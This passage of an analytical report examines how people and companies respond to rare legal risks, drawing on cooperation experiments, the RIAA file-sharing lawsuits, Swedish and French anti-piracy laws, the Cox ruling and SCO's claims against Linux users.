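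If all six players pay in half their money, the group reaches the target and each keeps €20. A player who pays nothing in a group that fails can expect to keep €4 when the chance of loss is 90 percent, €20 when it is 50 percent and €36 when it is 10 percent. Reaching the target is therefore clearly worth it only at 90 percent, and even then only about half of the groups managed it. Each player's best choice also depends on what the others pay. If the other five pay in €100, the sixth should add the missing €20. If they pay in only €70, the sixth can't reach the target even by paying in all their money, so they do best to pay nothing.

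Uncertainty about the target a group must reach to avoid a loss makes cooperation much harder, but uncertainty about the size of the loss does not. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg that varied how precisely players knew the target. Ten players could each buy up to ten chips at 10 cents and ten at €1, and every chip bought paid 5 cents to each player. If the group bought too few chips, every player lost €15. Ten groups played each version.

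| Chips needed | Groups that avoided the loss | Extra expected loss to a player who buys one chip fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | €15 |
| Somewhere from 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | About €1.50 |
| Somewhere from 140 to 160 | None | About €0.75 |
| Somewhere from 135 to 165 | None | About €0.50 |
| Somewhere from 100 to 200 | None | About €0.15 |

The right-hand column follows from the rules. When the target is exactly 150 and the group has just enough chips, one missing chip costs every player €15. When the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one missing chip raises the chance of the loss by about 1 percentage point, which costs each player about 15 cents on average. Skipping an expensive chip saves a player 95 cents, after subtracting the 5 cents it would have paid back. Selfish players should therefore cut back whenever the figure in the column is below 95 cents. This was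 the case in three versions, and every group in them failed.

Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether better information helps a group that starts out uncertain about how much it must contribute to avoid a loss. They put 240 people into groups of six and gave each person $40. In one version, players knew the target was $120. In the others, they knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and some groups learned a narrower range after five of the ten rounds. A range of $84 to $156 did not help. A range of $108 to $132 led players to contribute more and made the loss less likely, but not reliably.

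Hurlstone and colleagues note that when the target was uncertain in earlier experiments, players pledged less than they had proposed for the group and then paid less than they had pledged. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that some experiments found groups did better when they knew the probabilities of the possible targets, and that others found no significant difference.

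These games fit only some legal risks. A court's decision on whether Linux contained Unix code would not have depended on how carefully each retailer used Linux. Companies using AI agents would face a risk more like the one in these games if enough accidents led lawmakers to make all of them liable. Nobody knows how many accidents that would take, so each company could reason that its own extra testing would hardly change the outcome.

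### Telling managers about the law

In *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns and Intent to Adopt AI?*, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues ran an online experiment with more than 1,000 US managers, randomly choosing which ones would read about possible AI regulation. Those who did considered safety, privacy, bias and transparency more important, but were less inclined to adopt AI. They also planned to spend more on AI strategy and less on training employees or buying AI software.

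The result shows that legal information can change intentions even before anyone enforces a rule. It does not show whether managers were responding to the likely cost of regulation or simply to the reminder that AI carries legal risk. An experiment that also varied the chance of enforcement and the size of the penalty could distinguish these explanations. Like Hertwig's students who read the odds, the managers read about the risk, and their caution might fade after a year of using AI without legal trouble.

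### Small stakes and short horizons

The largest loss in Hertwig's experiment was 64 cents, and participants in Jaspersen's could lose only part of what they had earned by typing. Nobody can go bankrupt in such experiments, so they cannot show how a judgment-proof company behaves. But small stakes do not seem to explain why people neglect rare losses. Many people refused to buy insurance even in the experiment with large sums, and Wulff and colleagues found a similar gap whether or not people's choices affected their pay.

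A more serious limitation is that participants can click through dozens of outcomes in minutes, while a company may wait years between relevant lawsuits. In that time, staff leave and the company may come to depend on the technology, making it hard to give up even after the risk becomes clear. Companies also have lawyers, auditors and insurers whose job is to think about rare losses, while most laboratory participants decide alone.

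A risk also looks larger over a longer period. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, write that people prepare too little for rare catastrophes because they misperceive the risk. Broad bracketing means considering many exposures to a risk together instead of one at a time. A 1 percent chance of a ruling each year may seem negligible, but over 30 years the chance is 26 percent. A manager who expects to change jobs in three years faces only a 3 percent chance of a ruling before leaving.

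## Music file sharing: what surveys and tracking data say the lawsuits changed

In 2003, American record companies began suing ordinary people for sharing music over the internet. Researchers surveyed and tracked file sharers before and after the lawsuits began, so the case shows how people outside the laboratory react to a small risk of losing thousands of dollars when they have years to get used to it.

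### Clear law for users, unclear law for services

Shawn Fanning created Napster in 1999. The service kept a list on its own servers of which users had which songs. The record companies sued Napster that December. They left its users alone because, as Bachmann (2007) explains in *Lesson Spurned?*, they feared bad publicity from treating their customers as criminals. In March 2001 a court ordered Napster to stop the trade in copyrighted music, and the service shut down that July.

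Kazaa, Grokster and other programs took its place. They had no central list for a court to shut down, and in August 2004 an appeals court ruled that their makers were not liable for what users copied. Within a week, the record companies' trade group, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), sued 744 more users, according to Hits Daily Double's *RIAA Targets "Illegal" P2P*. In June 2005 the US Supreme Court overturned the appeals court's decision in the Grokster case. Two days later the RIAA announced another 784 suits, according to *RIAA v. The People* (2008) by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that opposed the suits.

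Judges disagreed about whether the makers of the software were liable, but the claim against users was clear whichever program they used. The main open question about users was whether putting a song in a shared folder counted as distributing it without proof that anyone had copied it.

The RIAA announced in June 2003 that it was gathering evidence against individual file sharers, and it sued the first 261 on 8 September. By EFF's count, record companies had sued, settled with or threatened at least 30,000 people by 2008. Most defendants settled for between $3,000 and $11,000, since a lawyer would usually have cost more. One defendant, a 12-year-old girl in New York public housing, settled for $2,000 and a public apology.

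Jammie Thomas, later Thomas-Rasset, was the first file sharer to face a jury. In 2007 it ordered her to pay $222,000 for sharing 24 songs. The judge threw out the verdict because he had wrongly told the jurors that she could be liable even if nobody had copied the songs from her. A second jury set the damages at $1.92 million in 2009, and a third set them at $1.5 million in 2010. The judge cut both awards to $54,000, but in 2012 an appeals court restored the original $222,000.

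These sums made headlines, but the chance of facing any claim was tiny. The RIAA filed 5,460 suits in 2004, and Pew Research Center's *14% of Internet users say they no longer download music files* (2004) estimated that 23 million American adults downloaded music that February. If all of them were at risk, about one in 4,200 faced a suit, and with a typical settlement of $3,000 the expected cost was about 70 cents a year. The companies sued only people who offered songs to others. If those at risk were the third of downloaders who told Pew that they used peer-to-peer networks, which link users' computers directly, the expected cost was still about $2. Enforcement swamping was almost complete, and people who knew the odds and cared only about money would have continued.

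### What people said and what trackers counted

Many people said they stopped downloading music after the lawsuits began. Pew Research Center's *The RIAA lawsuits against online music file sharers* (2004) reported that the share of American internet users who told telephone surveyors they downloaded music fell from 29 percent in spring 2003 to 14 percent in November and December, the fastest drop Pew had seen in any internet activity. In February 2004, a third of former downloaders, representing close to 6 million people, told Pew they had stopped because of the lawsuits.

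BigChampagne, a company that counted users by connecting to the networks itself, did not find the decline that Pew reported. News On 6 (2004) reports that the highest number of people online at once on the main file-sharing networks rose from 6.7 million in autumn 2003 to more than 8.8 million in early 2004. LimeWire, which made one of the programs, saw its numbers dip after the first lawsuits and recover within a few weeks. The market research firms NPD and Nielsen//NetRatings got results closer to Pew's.

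| Measure | Before the first suits | Late 2003 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet users who told Pew they downloaded music | 29% (spring) | 14% (November–December) | 18% (February 2004), 22% (January 2005) |
| People aged 13 and over who told NPD they downloaded from peer-to-peer networks | 20% (May) | 11% (September), 12% (November) | – |
| Kazaa's traffic as Nielsen measured it, with late June 2003 as 100 | 100 | 59 (late September) | – |
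| Most users online at once, as BigChampagne counted them | – | 6.7 million (autumn) | 8.8 million (early 2004) |

Some of the decline came before the RIAA had sued more than a handful of people. Nielsen found that visitors to Kazaa and two similar services fell by roughly 15 percent immediately after the June announcement. CNN Money (2003) reported that the number of music files shared by a panel of 40,000 people fell from 852 million in April 2003 to 655 million in June. Most of that drop came before the announcement, so the companies' April lawsuits against four students, or the start of the summer holidays, may explain it better. The holidays cannot explain Pew's result, because Pew compared spring with late autumn. Users seem to have reacted to the news that the industry would sue individuals, long before there were enough suits for them to estimate their chances of being sued.

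In *Impact of legal threats on online music sharing activity*, Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues (2006) tracked 2,056 Kazaa users in 2003 and 2004 rather than surveying them. They chose these users from 6,000 of the most active. At first, the users shared fewer files. Arnold, Darmon and colleagues (2014) note in *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates* that the legal threats had a much larger effect on people who shared many files than on people who shared few.

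That difference makes sense if people paid attention to whom the companies planned to sue. *Piracy, Music and Movies* (Adermon and Liang, 2010) describes research that found file sharing fell after the RIAA announced its lawsuits, then rose when the RIAA said that only major offenders were in danger. The second announcement resembles Kleiman's advice to choose targets in a known order, except that it also reassured everyone who wasn't a major offender.

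Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that plenty of music remained available. A song can be downloaded as long as a few people online still offer it, so even a large fall in sharing may barely reduce the selection. Their sample came from the most active users of a single network, so it is weak evidence about occasional downloaders. Anyone who switched from Kazaa to another program would also have appeared to stop sharing.

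### Why the measurements disagree

Eric Garland, BigChampagne's chief executive, thought that Pew could no longer get honest answers because the suits had stigmatised downloading. Pew's researchers agreed that some people might have become less willing to admit it. But comScore, which recorded the programs running on its panel members' computers, also found declines. Between November 2002 and November 2003, the number of people running Kazaa fell by 15 percent and the number running Grokster by 59 percent. Lying to telephone interviewers cannot explain these declines, although panel members knew that comScore was monitoring them and may have behaved differently.

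Some of the people who left Kazaa switched to other ways of sharing music. comScore counted 5 million fewer people running Kazaa in February 2004 than in November 2003, but more people running smaller programs such as BitTorrent and eMule. Pew Research Center (2004) concluded that some users were moving away from the most closely watched networks. Others swapped songs by email or instant message, which the RIAA's investigators could not see. BigChampagne would have missed these private exchanges too, but it added several networks together, so users who switched between those networks stayed in its total.

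BigChampagne's figures probably exaggerate the growth in the number of people sharing files. The rise from 6.7 to 8.8 million starts in autumn 2003, just after the fall that Nielsen recorded, so part of it may have been a recovery. A count of people online at the same moment also rises when the same people stay connected for longer, as broadband allowed. Still, the growth lasted too long to be only a recovery. Hypebot's *P2P Hits All Time High Despite Lawsuits* reports that BigChampagne's average for US users rose from 2.89 million in September 2003 to 6.98 million in a later December.

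Pew's figures after 2003 can overstate illegal downloading, because its question did not distinguish between legal and illegal downloads. Apple opened its iTunes shop in 2003, and by February 2004, 3 percent of internet users were using paid services. These customers could account for most of the 4-percentage-point rise since the previous survey in the share of internet users who downloaded music. By January 2005, according to Bachmann, 22 percent of internet users downloaded music, but only 12 percent had obtained any from peer-to-peer networks, while 10 percent had used legal shops.

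Bachmann reads the same surveys as evidence that the lawsuits' deterrent effect wore off. The rebound in downloading was widespread. Among people aged 18 to 29, the share who downloaded music halved from 52 percent, then rose to 40 percent. But some of these downloaders had become paying customers, so the rise overstates how many people stopped worrying about lawsuits.

Bachmann also found that the share of internet users who offered files to others stayed at about 21 percent during 2003 and reached 24 percent by 2005. This is strange because the lawsuits targeted only people who offered files, so well-informed users would have stopped sharing and kept downloading. But the finding depends heavily on its starting point. Pew had found in June 2003 that 28 percent of internet users shared files, and a fall from there to 20 percent by the end of the year would be substantial. Pew's question also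 covered photographs and games, which the RIAA did not care about.

It is also unclear whether fear was the main reason people stopped. In January 2005, 26 percent of former downloaders said they had quit because they were afraid of trouble or had heard about the suits, and 10 percent because they had decided it was wrong. Others complained of viruses or slow downloads. Only 142 people answered this question, so the percentages are rough.

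The RIAA argues that file sharing would have grown more without the lawsuits. Intellectual Property Watch's *Both Sides Claim Victory in US Music Industry File Sharing Litigation* (2008) reports that the RIAA cited NPD figures showing that 6.9 million households downloaded music from peer-to-peer networks in April 2003 and 7.8 million in March 2007. That is a 13 percent rise over a period when broadband use more than doubled. The suits may have slowed growth, but so may iTunes, and both were present nationwide at the same time. Separating their effects requires comparing a place where the legal risk changed with a similar place where it did not.

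### New laws in Sweden and France

On 1 April 2009, a Swedish law took effect that let copyright owners ask a court to make an internet provider identify the customer behind an IP address used for file sharing. Internet traffic in Sweden fell by 40 percent that day. Adermon and Liang used Norway and Finland, which had no such reform, to estimate what Swedish traffic would otherwise have been.

| Period in 2009 | Effect on internet traffic | Effect on sales of CDs and other physical music | Effect on digital music sales |
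|---|---|---|---|
| April–June | −22.5% | +31% | +23% (could be chance) |
| July–September | −14% | +23% | +83% |
| October–December | −1.5% (could be chance) | +9% (could be chance) | +100% |

If file sharing made up half of all traffic, it fell by about 37 percent over the first six months. *Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014), the later version of the study, gives slightly different estimates for those months, with traffic falling by 16 percent and music sales rising by 36 percent. Both effects almost disappeared afterwards.

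When the earlier version came out in October 2010, no court had convicted anyone under the law, and the first requests for customers' names were still under appeal. TorrentFreak's *Anti-Piracy Law Boosted Music Sales, Plunged Internet Traffic* (2014) quotes Adermon and Liang as saying that deterrence faded quickly, possibly because there were few cases and they moved slowly. Swedes had first reacted to a description of the risk and then, like the participants in Hertwig's experiments, learned from experience, in this case months without a conviction.

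Some of the initial fall in traffic may have been a response to the highly publicised trial of four people who ran The Pirate Bay, a large Swedish file-sharing site. The law took effect during the trial, and a court convicted them on 17 April. Traffic may have returned partly because people had started streaming music and films legally, in which case file sharing stayed low for longer than six months.

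France took a more gradual approach, with a law known as Hadopi after the agency that enforced it. The agency could warn people twice. If it caught them a third time within a year, it could refer them to a court, which could suspend their internet accounts for up to a month. Parliament began its main debate in March 2009, the law took effect in October, and the agency sent its first warnings in September 2010.

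*The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) compares iTunes sales in France with sales in five other European countries and estimates that the law raised French sales by 22 to 25 percent. The rise began in spring 2009, when French people were searching for "Hadopi" online, more than a year before the agency of that name contacted anyone. It was still visible in May 2011, when the data ended and the agency had not yet imposed any penalty. The gap between France and the other countries may have been narrowing, but the data were too noisy to confirm it.

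Arnold and colleagues doubt that fear explains the rise in sales. They surveyed French internet users and found that those who thought detection more likely were no less likely to share files illegally and did not share less. People who knew many other file sharers tended to move to channels that the agency did not monitor. Arnold and colleagues therefore attribute the extra sales to public education and to publicity about legal shops. However, their survey cannot rule out that a brief scare in 2009 raised sales but had passed by the time people answered.

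Techdirt's *iPhone Data Debunks Recording Industry's Report* offered iPhone sales as another explanation, since iPhone owners could buy music from iTunes. Danaher and colleagues have some evidence against this kind of explanation, because sales rose by 30 percent in the genres that people pirated most and only 7 percent in those they pirated least. But the 30 percent is their estimate for rap and hip-hop, and by their own test, a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance. The record companies' international trade body also paid Danaher to present the results and write a non-technical version, although the researchers say they worked independently.

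By December 2013 the French agency had sent 2.4 million first warnings, and 54 cases had led to legal action. File sharers who waited to see what happened to others would have had little reason to fear legal action.

### Did legal services end file sharing?

Lawsuits and paid downloads together did not replace file sharing. In January 2008, the record industry's international body estimated that people downloaded 20 songs illegally for each one they bought. By then the iTunes store had been open for almost five years, and the RIAA had been suing file sharers for more than four.

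Free streaming seems to have made a larger difference. Adermon and Liang cite Swedish surveys of about 1,000 people each. In June 2009, 60 percent of file sharers said they had stopped or cut back because of the new law, and about half of these had turned to free streaming funded by advertising. Only 2 percent had taken out a paid subscription. A year later, people who were sharing less were asked why and could give more than one reason. Fifty-six percent named Spotify, a streaming service with a free version, and 34 percent named the law.

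The sales figures fit these answers. The gain in physical sales faded as traffic recovered, but digital sales kept growing and were about double their expected level by the end of 2009. The law may have pushed people to try Spotify, and they may have stayed because they liked it or had got used to it. That would explain how a scare lasting a few months could have a longer effect. The surveys cannot show how much the law contributed, because Spotify was spreading anyway and there was no comparable survey in Norway or Finland. In Sweden, the share of people who never used file-sharing sites for music rose only from 57 to 61 percent that year.

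Pew, NPD and comScore all measured real declines in file sharing, and Swedish traffic fell within a day. Threats could change behaviour quickly, but the change lasted only where people had something convenient to switch to. The evidence does not support the RIAA's claim that suing individuals was among its most effective weapons, at least over the long run.

### Internet providers and the Cox ruling

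Copyright owners also tried to enlist file sharers' internet providers. In 2013, five large American providers began a joint scheme that sent customers up to six warnings. Cox, which had about 6 million subscribers, ran its own system and could cut off a customer after 13 notices. Over about two years, it disconnected 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and temporary suspensions had ended 98 percent of the infringement identified in the notices.

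In 2019 a jury found Cox liable for its users' infringement and awarded $1 billion, about $100,000 for each of 10,017 works (AIPLA, *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music*, 2026). The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the finding on 25 March 2026, limiting this kind of liability to suppliers that intend their users to infringe.

Before this ruling, a supplier that knew about infringement and materially contributed to it could also be liable. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, writes that seven of the nine justices seem to have rejected that test. The other two agreed that Cox was not liable, but only because the record companies could not prove that it meant to help infringers. Justice Sotomayor, writing for both, warned that a provider could now knowingly sell a connection to a customer whom another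 provider had cut off for years of piracy. In her view, the ruling also makes a 1998 law pointless. That law protects providers from secondary liability if they have a reasonable policy for disconnecting repeat infringers, and providers that face no liability don't need its protection.

The ruling came more than 26 years after the record companies sued Napster. In 2001, 2005 and 2026, courts changed or clarified what a supplier could be liable for, while the basic rule for users stayed the same. An internet provider that guessed wrong about its liability could have owed $1 billion, while a typical user who did so owed about $3,000.

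## Linux and software patents: what adopters said and what they did

A Kazaa user could easily have found out that sharing songs was illegal, but a company that writes or installs software has no comparable way to check for patents. Programmers can avoid infringing copyright by not copying other people's code, but a patent protects a method however the code is written, so a single patent can cover a great deal. *The Impact of Intellectual Property Enforcement on Open Source Software Adoption* (Wen, Forman and Graham, 2010) describes a typical case. In June 2006, FireStar and DataTern sued Red Hat, a large distributor of Linux and other open-source software (software whose code anyone may read, change and share). Their patent covered a method of connecting a program built from self-contained "objects" to a database that keeps its data in tables, which many business programs need to do.

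The threat of triple damages discourages companies from looking for patents they might infringe, although Lemley notes that in 2007 the US appeals court for patent cases limited this penalty to companies that acted recklessly after learning of a patent.

### Ignoring patents as an industry norm

Lemley argues that technology companies deal with this by ignoring patents at every stage, from research through litigation. Their lawyers usually don't search for earlier patents before applying for new ones, and the company launches its product and waits to see whether anyone complains. In computing and electronics, where many patent owners make no products, companies commonly ignore the first letter telling them to stop, because suing is expensive and some senders never follow up. Companies that are sued keep selling the product while the case runs. When Lemley wrote, Intel, Cisco and Microsoft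 together faced nearly 100 patent suits at a time and hundreds more threats each year, and all three kept making products.

Costs help to explain this. A high-stakes patent case cost each side about $3 million before trial and $5 million if it went to trial. Suppose a product has 1,000 components and a proper patent search costs $10,000 for each. The search would cost $10 million, as much as taking two such cases through trial, and could still miss a relevant patent.

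Lemley's claim that "virtually everyone" ignores patents is stronger than the evidence for it, some of which comes from private remarks by companies' own lawyers. In a 2003 survey of managers responsible for patents, 53 percent disagreed that their company always searched for patents before starting development, so a large minority may have done so. In the same survey, 23 percent said that competitors' patents played an important part in decisions to abandon promising products late in development. Lemley treats that figure as low, but a company that ignored patents completely would never abandon a product because of them. Stanford Law School reports that in a later survey by one of its professors, Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, 37 percent of electronics and software researchers said they had been told not to read patents.

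Eisenberg, another patent scholar, points out that users may not know about a patent and its owner may not know who is using the invention, so high costs limit enforcement as well as compliance.

In Lemley's account, if companies secured patent rights before starting work, as builders do with land, Intel could not start building a chip factory until it had found and licensed every patent that anyone might later assert. Patent owners would be paid sooner and lawsuits might almost disappear, but research and new products would have to wait for permission. Lemley therefore calls ignoring patents a "workaround" and would prefer a market that paid inventors without letting any one of them hold up a whole product.

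Ignoring patents works partly because patent owners usually come forward one at a time, each with a claim on a small part of a product. SCO's claim on Linux was harder to ignore because SCO claimed code that every user ran.

### SCO's claim on Linux

SCO sued IBM for $1 billion on 7 March 2003 and later raised the claim to $3 billion. It accused IBM of breaking its Unix licences by copying Unix code into the Linux kernel, the core of every version of Linux. An analyst said at the time that SCO believed recent kernels contained so much of the disputed code that developers would have to start again from an older version.

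*The Implications of Incumbent Intellectual Property Strategies for Open Source Software Success* (Wen, 2012) reports that after sending its warning letters, SCO asked corporate users for a licence fee of about $700 per server. A retail chain with 300 Linux servers could have bought licences for about $210,000, but it could not be sure that SCO owned the rights it was selling. Novell, another software company, also claimed to own the Unix copyrights, and Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said that he had written some of the disputed files himself.

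By late 2004, SCO had warned roughly 1,500 companies but sued only two Linux users, the car-parts retailer AutoZone and the carmaker DaimlerChrysler. A warned company's risk of being sued was therefore around one in 750, and the main danger was a ruling against Linux itself.

That ruling never came. In 2010 a jury found that Novell, not SCO, owned the Unix copyrights. SCO had gone bankrupt by then, and according to an order of the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, its core remaining claims by 2013 included IBM's use of SCO code in AIX, IBM's version of Unix. WRAL TechWire reports that IBM settled for $14.25 million and that SCO's estate gave up any claim that Linux violated its rights. Xinuos, which had bought part of SCO's business in 2011, sued IBM over related code in 2021. *IBM Defeats Software Co. In Copyright Fight At 2nd Circ* (Lidgett, 2026) reports that the appeals court ruled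 on 10 August 2026 that Xinuos had sued too late. Xinuos plans to ask the full court to reconsider, according to Techzine's *A stale Unix case haunts IBM*.

Companies that ignored SCO therefore lost nothing by it, but this is weak evidence that they judged the risk well, because a misjudged risk can also turn out harmless. What they said and did in 2003, before anyone knew the outcome, is better evidence.

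### What users said

Most Linux users who answered surveys said the SCO dispute would not change their plans. *Linux Users Standing Fast Despite SCO Legal Threats, InternetWeek Readers Say* (2003) puts the figure at 91 percent, but readers chose whether to respond, and those angry with SCO may have been the most likely to do so. Evans Data's *Only One in Ten Linux Developers Said the SCO Lawsuit will Impact* (2003) reports a survey of more than 400 Linux developers. More than 70 percent thought the lawsuit probably or definitely would not affect their company's decision to use Linux, 12 percent thought it would, and 17 percent had no opinion.

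Floyd's *New Survey Finds No Linux ‘Chill’ From SCO Suit* describes a survey of 15 companies by the Robert Frances Group, a consulting firm. None of the 15 thought it was liable, and about half had asked their lawyers. Many believed that the GPL, the licence that covers Linux, protected them, but Linux's programmers could not license code that belonged to someone else. The companies also thought that SCO would struggle to extend its case to them because they had not meant to harm SCO, but copyright infringement does not require intent. At least some of their confidence came from misunderstanding the law rather than from a careful estimate that the risk was small.

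Professional advisers were more cautious. George Weiss of the research firm Gartner told clients not to pay SCO, to keep quiet about their use of Linux and, where possible, to delay installing high-performance Linux systems until the end of March 2004. At least five other companies that Floyd contacted refused to discuss whether the dispute had slowed their plans.

Lundquist (2003), in *SCO Suit Gives Pause*, found that the customers he contacted were still considering Linux and developing software for it, but were putting off installing it for daily use until the legal position was clearer. The surveys had missed this delay. One IT manager said his company was only testing Linux and might wait for the outcome. Another adviser to the magazine thought the dispute was not worth worrying about, because companies could add the cost of any settlement to the price of the product.

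### What sales and downloads recorded

Sales of Linux servers kept growing after SCO sued. eWeek's *Does SCO Matter?* (2004) cites figures from the research firm IDC showing revenue up 49 percent and units up 38 percent in mid-2004, after eight straight quarters of double-digit growth. But the growth had begun before the lawsuit, and the figures don't show how fast Linux would have grown without it.

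Estimating that requires a comparison with similar software that the lawsuit did not threaten. Wen and colleagues tracked monthly downloads of 3,928 projects on SourceForge, then the largest site for open-source projects, from January 2002 to July 2003. They stopped there because Red Hat sued SCO in August, which might have changed users' minds again. They expected the lawsuit to harm two groups in particular: about 65 Linux kernel projects, which might contain the same disputed code, and about 17 business programs that ran only on Linux, such as a till system for shops. The remaining projects served as the comparison group.

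Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose a kernel project and an unrelated project each have 1,000 downloads a month before the lawsuit. Afterwards, the unrelated project has 900 and the kernel project has 774. The kernel project would presumably also have had 900 without the lawsuit, so the estimated effect is the fall from 900 to 774, or 14 percent. In simplified form, the equation is

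log(downloads) = project's usual level + time effects + *β* × threatened × after,

where "threatened" is 1 for projects in the group under study, "after" is 1 for months after the lawsuit began, and both are otherwise 0. For kernel projects, *β* was −0.152, and 1 − e^(−0.152) is 14 percent. For the business programs *β* was −0.457, a fall of 37 percent.

Wen's dissertation added controls for the number of developers and the type of licence. It also examined developer activity, measured by how many bug reports and requests each project's programmers handled. The journal version is Wen, Forman and Graham (2013), *The Impact of Intellectual Property Rights Enforcement on Open Source Software Project*.

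| Fall compared with other projects after SCO sued | 2010 paper | 2012 dissertation | 2013 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of Linux kernel projects | 14% | 15–16% | 15% |
| Downloads of business programs that run only on Linux | 37% | 34–35% | 34% |
| Developer activity on Linux kernel projects | – | 45–47% | 45% |
| Developer activity on business programs that run only on Linux | – | 86–87% | 86% |

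The dissertation's summary gives the third of these figures as 60 percent, but that is *β* (about −0.60) read as a percentage. The correct conversion is 45 percent, the figure in the article. The 86 percent fall deserves little weight, because only two of the 904 projects in the dissertation's sample were business programs that ran only on Linux.

The evidence that the lawsuit reduced downloads is stronger for kernel projects than for business programs. Kernel projects were gaining on other projects in the three months before the lawsuit, so the timing of their fall is consistent with the lawsuit causing it. Downloads of the business programs were already about 18 percent below the comparison group's trend before the lawsuit, so the lawsuit probably explains only part of their estimated 37 percent fall. The estimate dropped to 30 percent when Wen and colleagues compared these programs only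 with business programs that could run on other systems. In the dissertation it was about 26 percent and not statistically significant by the usual standard.

The FireStar lawsuit, which came three years later and concerned a patent instead of a copyright, was followed by a similar drop in downloads. Downloads of projects that used the kind of database method in dispute fell 11 percent more than those of other projects. Downloads of programs related to JBoss, the Red Hat product at issue, fell 16 percent more, and had not been falling beforehand. Each group had only a few dozen projects, but similar results in two separate cases make coincidence less likely.

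The method would also overstate the loss if users switched from a threatened project to a similar one in the comparison group. It would understate the loss if the lawsuit put people off open-source software in general, because the comparison group would have fallen too.

### Why the findings fit together

The Evans Data survey could suggest that 12 percent of companies stopped adopting Linux. If they did, downloads might have fallen by about 12 percent, which is close to the 14 or 15 percent that Wen and colleagues found for kernel projects. The match may be luck, since the survey covered people already committed to Linux while the downloads included newcomers. Still, use can fall noticeably even when most people surveyed are unconcerned.

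Delay explains more of the difference. Companies that kept testing Linux but put off installing it could truthfully say in a survey that their plans had not changed. Their delay would lower downloads in a study that covered only five months after the lawsuit, but sales could still recover by mid-2004. The explanation also fits the laboratory finding that a warning about a rare loss has the most effect when it is new, although no download data cover the following year to confirm it.

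Companies may also have kept Linux while hesitating to become more dependent on it. Wen found a significant fall among business programs that ran only on Linux, but not across all Linux-only programs. A shop that can no longer run its tills must buy a new system, move its data and retrain its staff, while someone who can no longer play a Linux game loses little. If switching would cost a chain $2 million and its managers thought there was a 5 percent chance of a ruling that forced it, the expected cost would be $100,000, even if the chain never paid SCO anything.

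The models of legal uncertainty imply that a company should become less cautious when it cannot check whether it infringes a patent. The fall in downloads is not clear evidence against them, because companies that feared having to replace their systems had a good reason to wait, even if uncertainty itself did not put them off.

Even companies that kept adopting Linux changed how they made the decision. eWeek reported that in-house lawyers now took part in buying software, and that new firms were advising on the legal risks of open-source code.

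### Indemnities, pledges and pools

A retailer with 300 servers could do little about a ruling that would affect every Linux user. IBM had much more at stake. In 2001 it had announced a $1 billion investment in Linux over three years, and it sold hardware, software and services to go with it. At first, though, IBM refused to indemnify its customers against SCO's claims. Laura DiDio of the Yankee Group, a research firm, called this a "disservice" to Linux users, arguing that large companies would not rely on Linux without strong indemnities.

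Suppliers soon took on more of the risk. Red Hat set up a legal fund for open-source developers and promised to indemnify its customers. In January 2004, IBM and the Open Source Development Labs, an industry group, created a fund to protect customers whom SCO sued. These promises could be expensive; Wen reports that Red Hat set aside $43 million to settle intellectual property claims over JBoss. An indemnity also gives the supplier a reason to investigate and fight a claim that no single customer would find worth contesting.

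IBM also promised not to assert its own patents against the Linux kernel. It did so in August 2004, after a consultancy reported that several large companies held patents that might affect the kernel. In January 2005 it pledged 500 patents for free use by anyone working on or using open-source software, and other companies added 29 more. A pledge like this lets a start-up use the patented technology without a licence and removes one possible claimant, but it offers no protection from anyone else's patents.

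*Opening Up Intellectual Property Strategy* (Wen, Ceccagnoli and Forman, 2016) examined whether IBM's patent pledge encouraged start-ups to release open-source products. It followed 2,054 US software start-ups from 1999 to 2009 and recorded 242 market entries, each being a start-up's first open-source product in a given market. IBM had pledged many patents in some of the 33 markets, such as operating systems, and few in others. In markets where the pledge was 10 percent larger, measured by the number of legal claims in the patents, start-ups entered 1 to 3 percent more often. If that relationship held for larger changes, doubling the pledge would go with roughly 7 to 24 percent more entry. In markets where new inventions built heavily on earlier ones, a 10 percent larger pledge went with 4 to 5.5 percent more entry, compared with 0.6 to 1.3 percent in other markets.

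Two checks suggest that a general boom in these markets does not fully explain the increase. Products under proprietary licences, which the pledge did not cover, showed no similar increase, and the association did not appear before SCO sued IBM. But IBM pledged the most patents in the markets where it already held the most, and it supported Linux in several other ways at about the same time. The study therefore treats the pledge as a proxy for IBM's whole strategy and cannot isolate the pledge's own effect. The pledged patents do not seem to have been low-value ones, because later inventors had cited them about as often as comparable IBM patents, although they contained slightly fewer legal claims.

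The Open Invention Network extended this approach to many companies. It lets anyone use its patents for free if they promise not to sue over Linux-related software. Each new member is one fewer possible claimant, so new members lower everyone's risk in a way that new users alone don't.

Microsoft's change of policy, from asserting patents against Linux to joining the Open Invention Network in 2018, shows how much one member can matter. In 2007 Microsoft said that Linux and other open-source programs infringed 235 of its patents, but it did not list them, so users could not check the claim or change the code to avoid infringing. In February 2009 it sued TomTom, a maker of car navigation devices, over eight patents, three of them on managing files. The companies settled within five weeks, before any court ruled on whether the patents were valid.

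Other companies bought patents to defend themselves. When Google acquired the phone maker Motorola, Google's chief executive, Larry Page, said Motorola's patents would help protect Google's Linux-based phone system, Android, from Microsoft and Apple. Google sold Motorola to Lenovo in 2014 but kept most of the patents. Android had already reached 60 percent of the smartphone market by early 2012, despite a series of lawsuits.

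Google's patents deter rivals that sell products, because Google can threaten to sue them in return. That threat has little effect on patent owners that sell nothing, who also have less reason to join a patent pool. Defensive patents and pools therefore leave Linux users exposed to these owners, whose first letters technology companies commonly ignore, according to Lemley.

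## GPL enforcement: when the community itself holds the claim

SCO wanted companies to pay for using Linux. The programmers who wrote Linux and other free software also had legal claims against companies that broke the GPL. But they wanted companies to use their software, which shaped what they asked for when they enforced those claims.

### How the licence works

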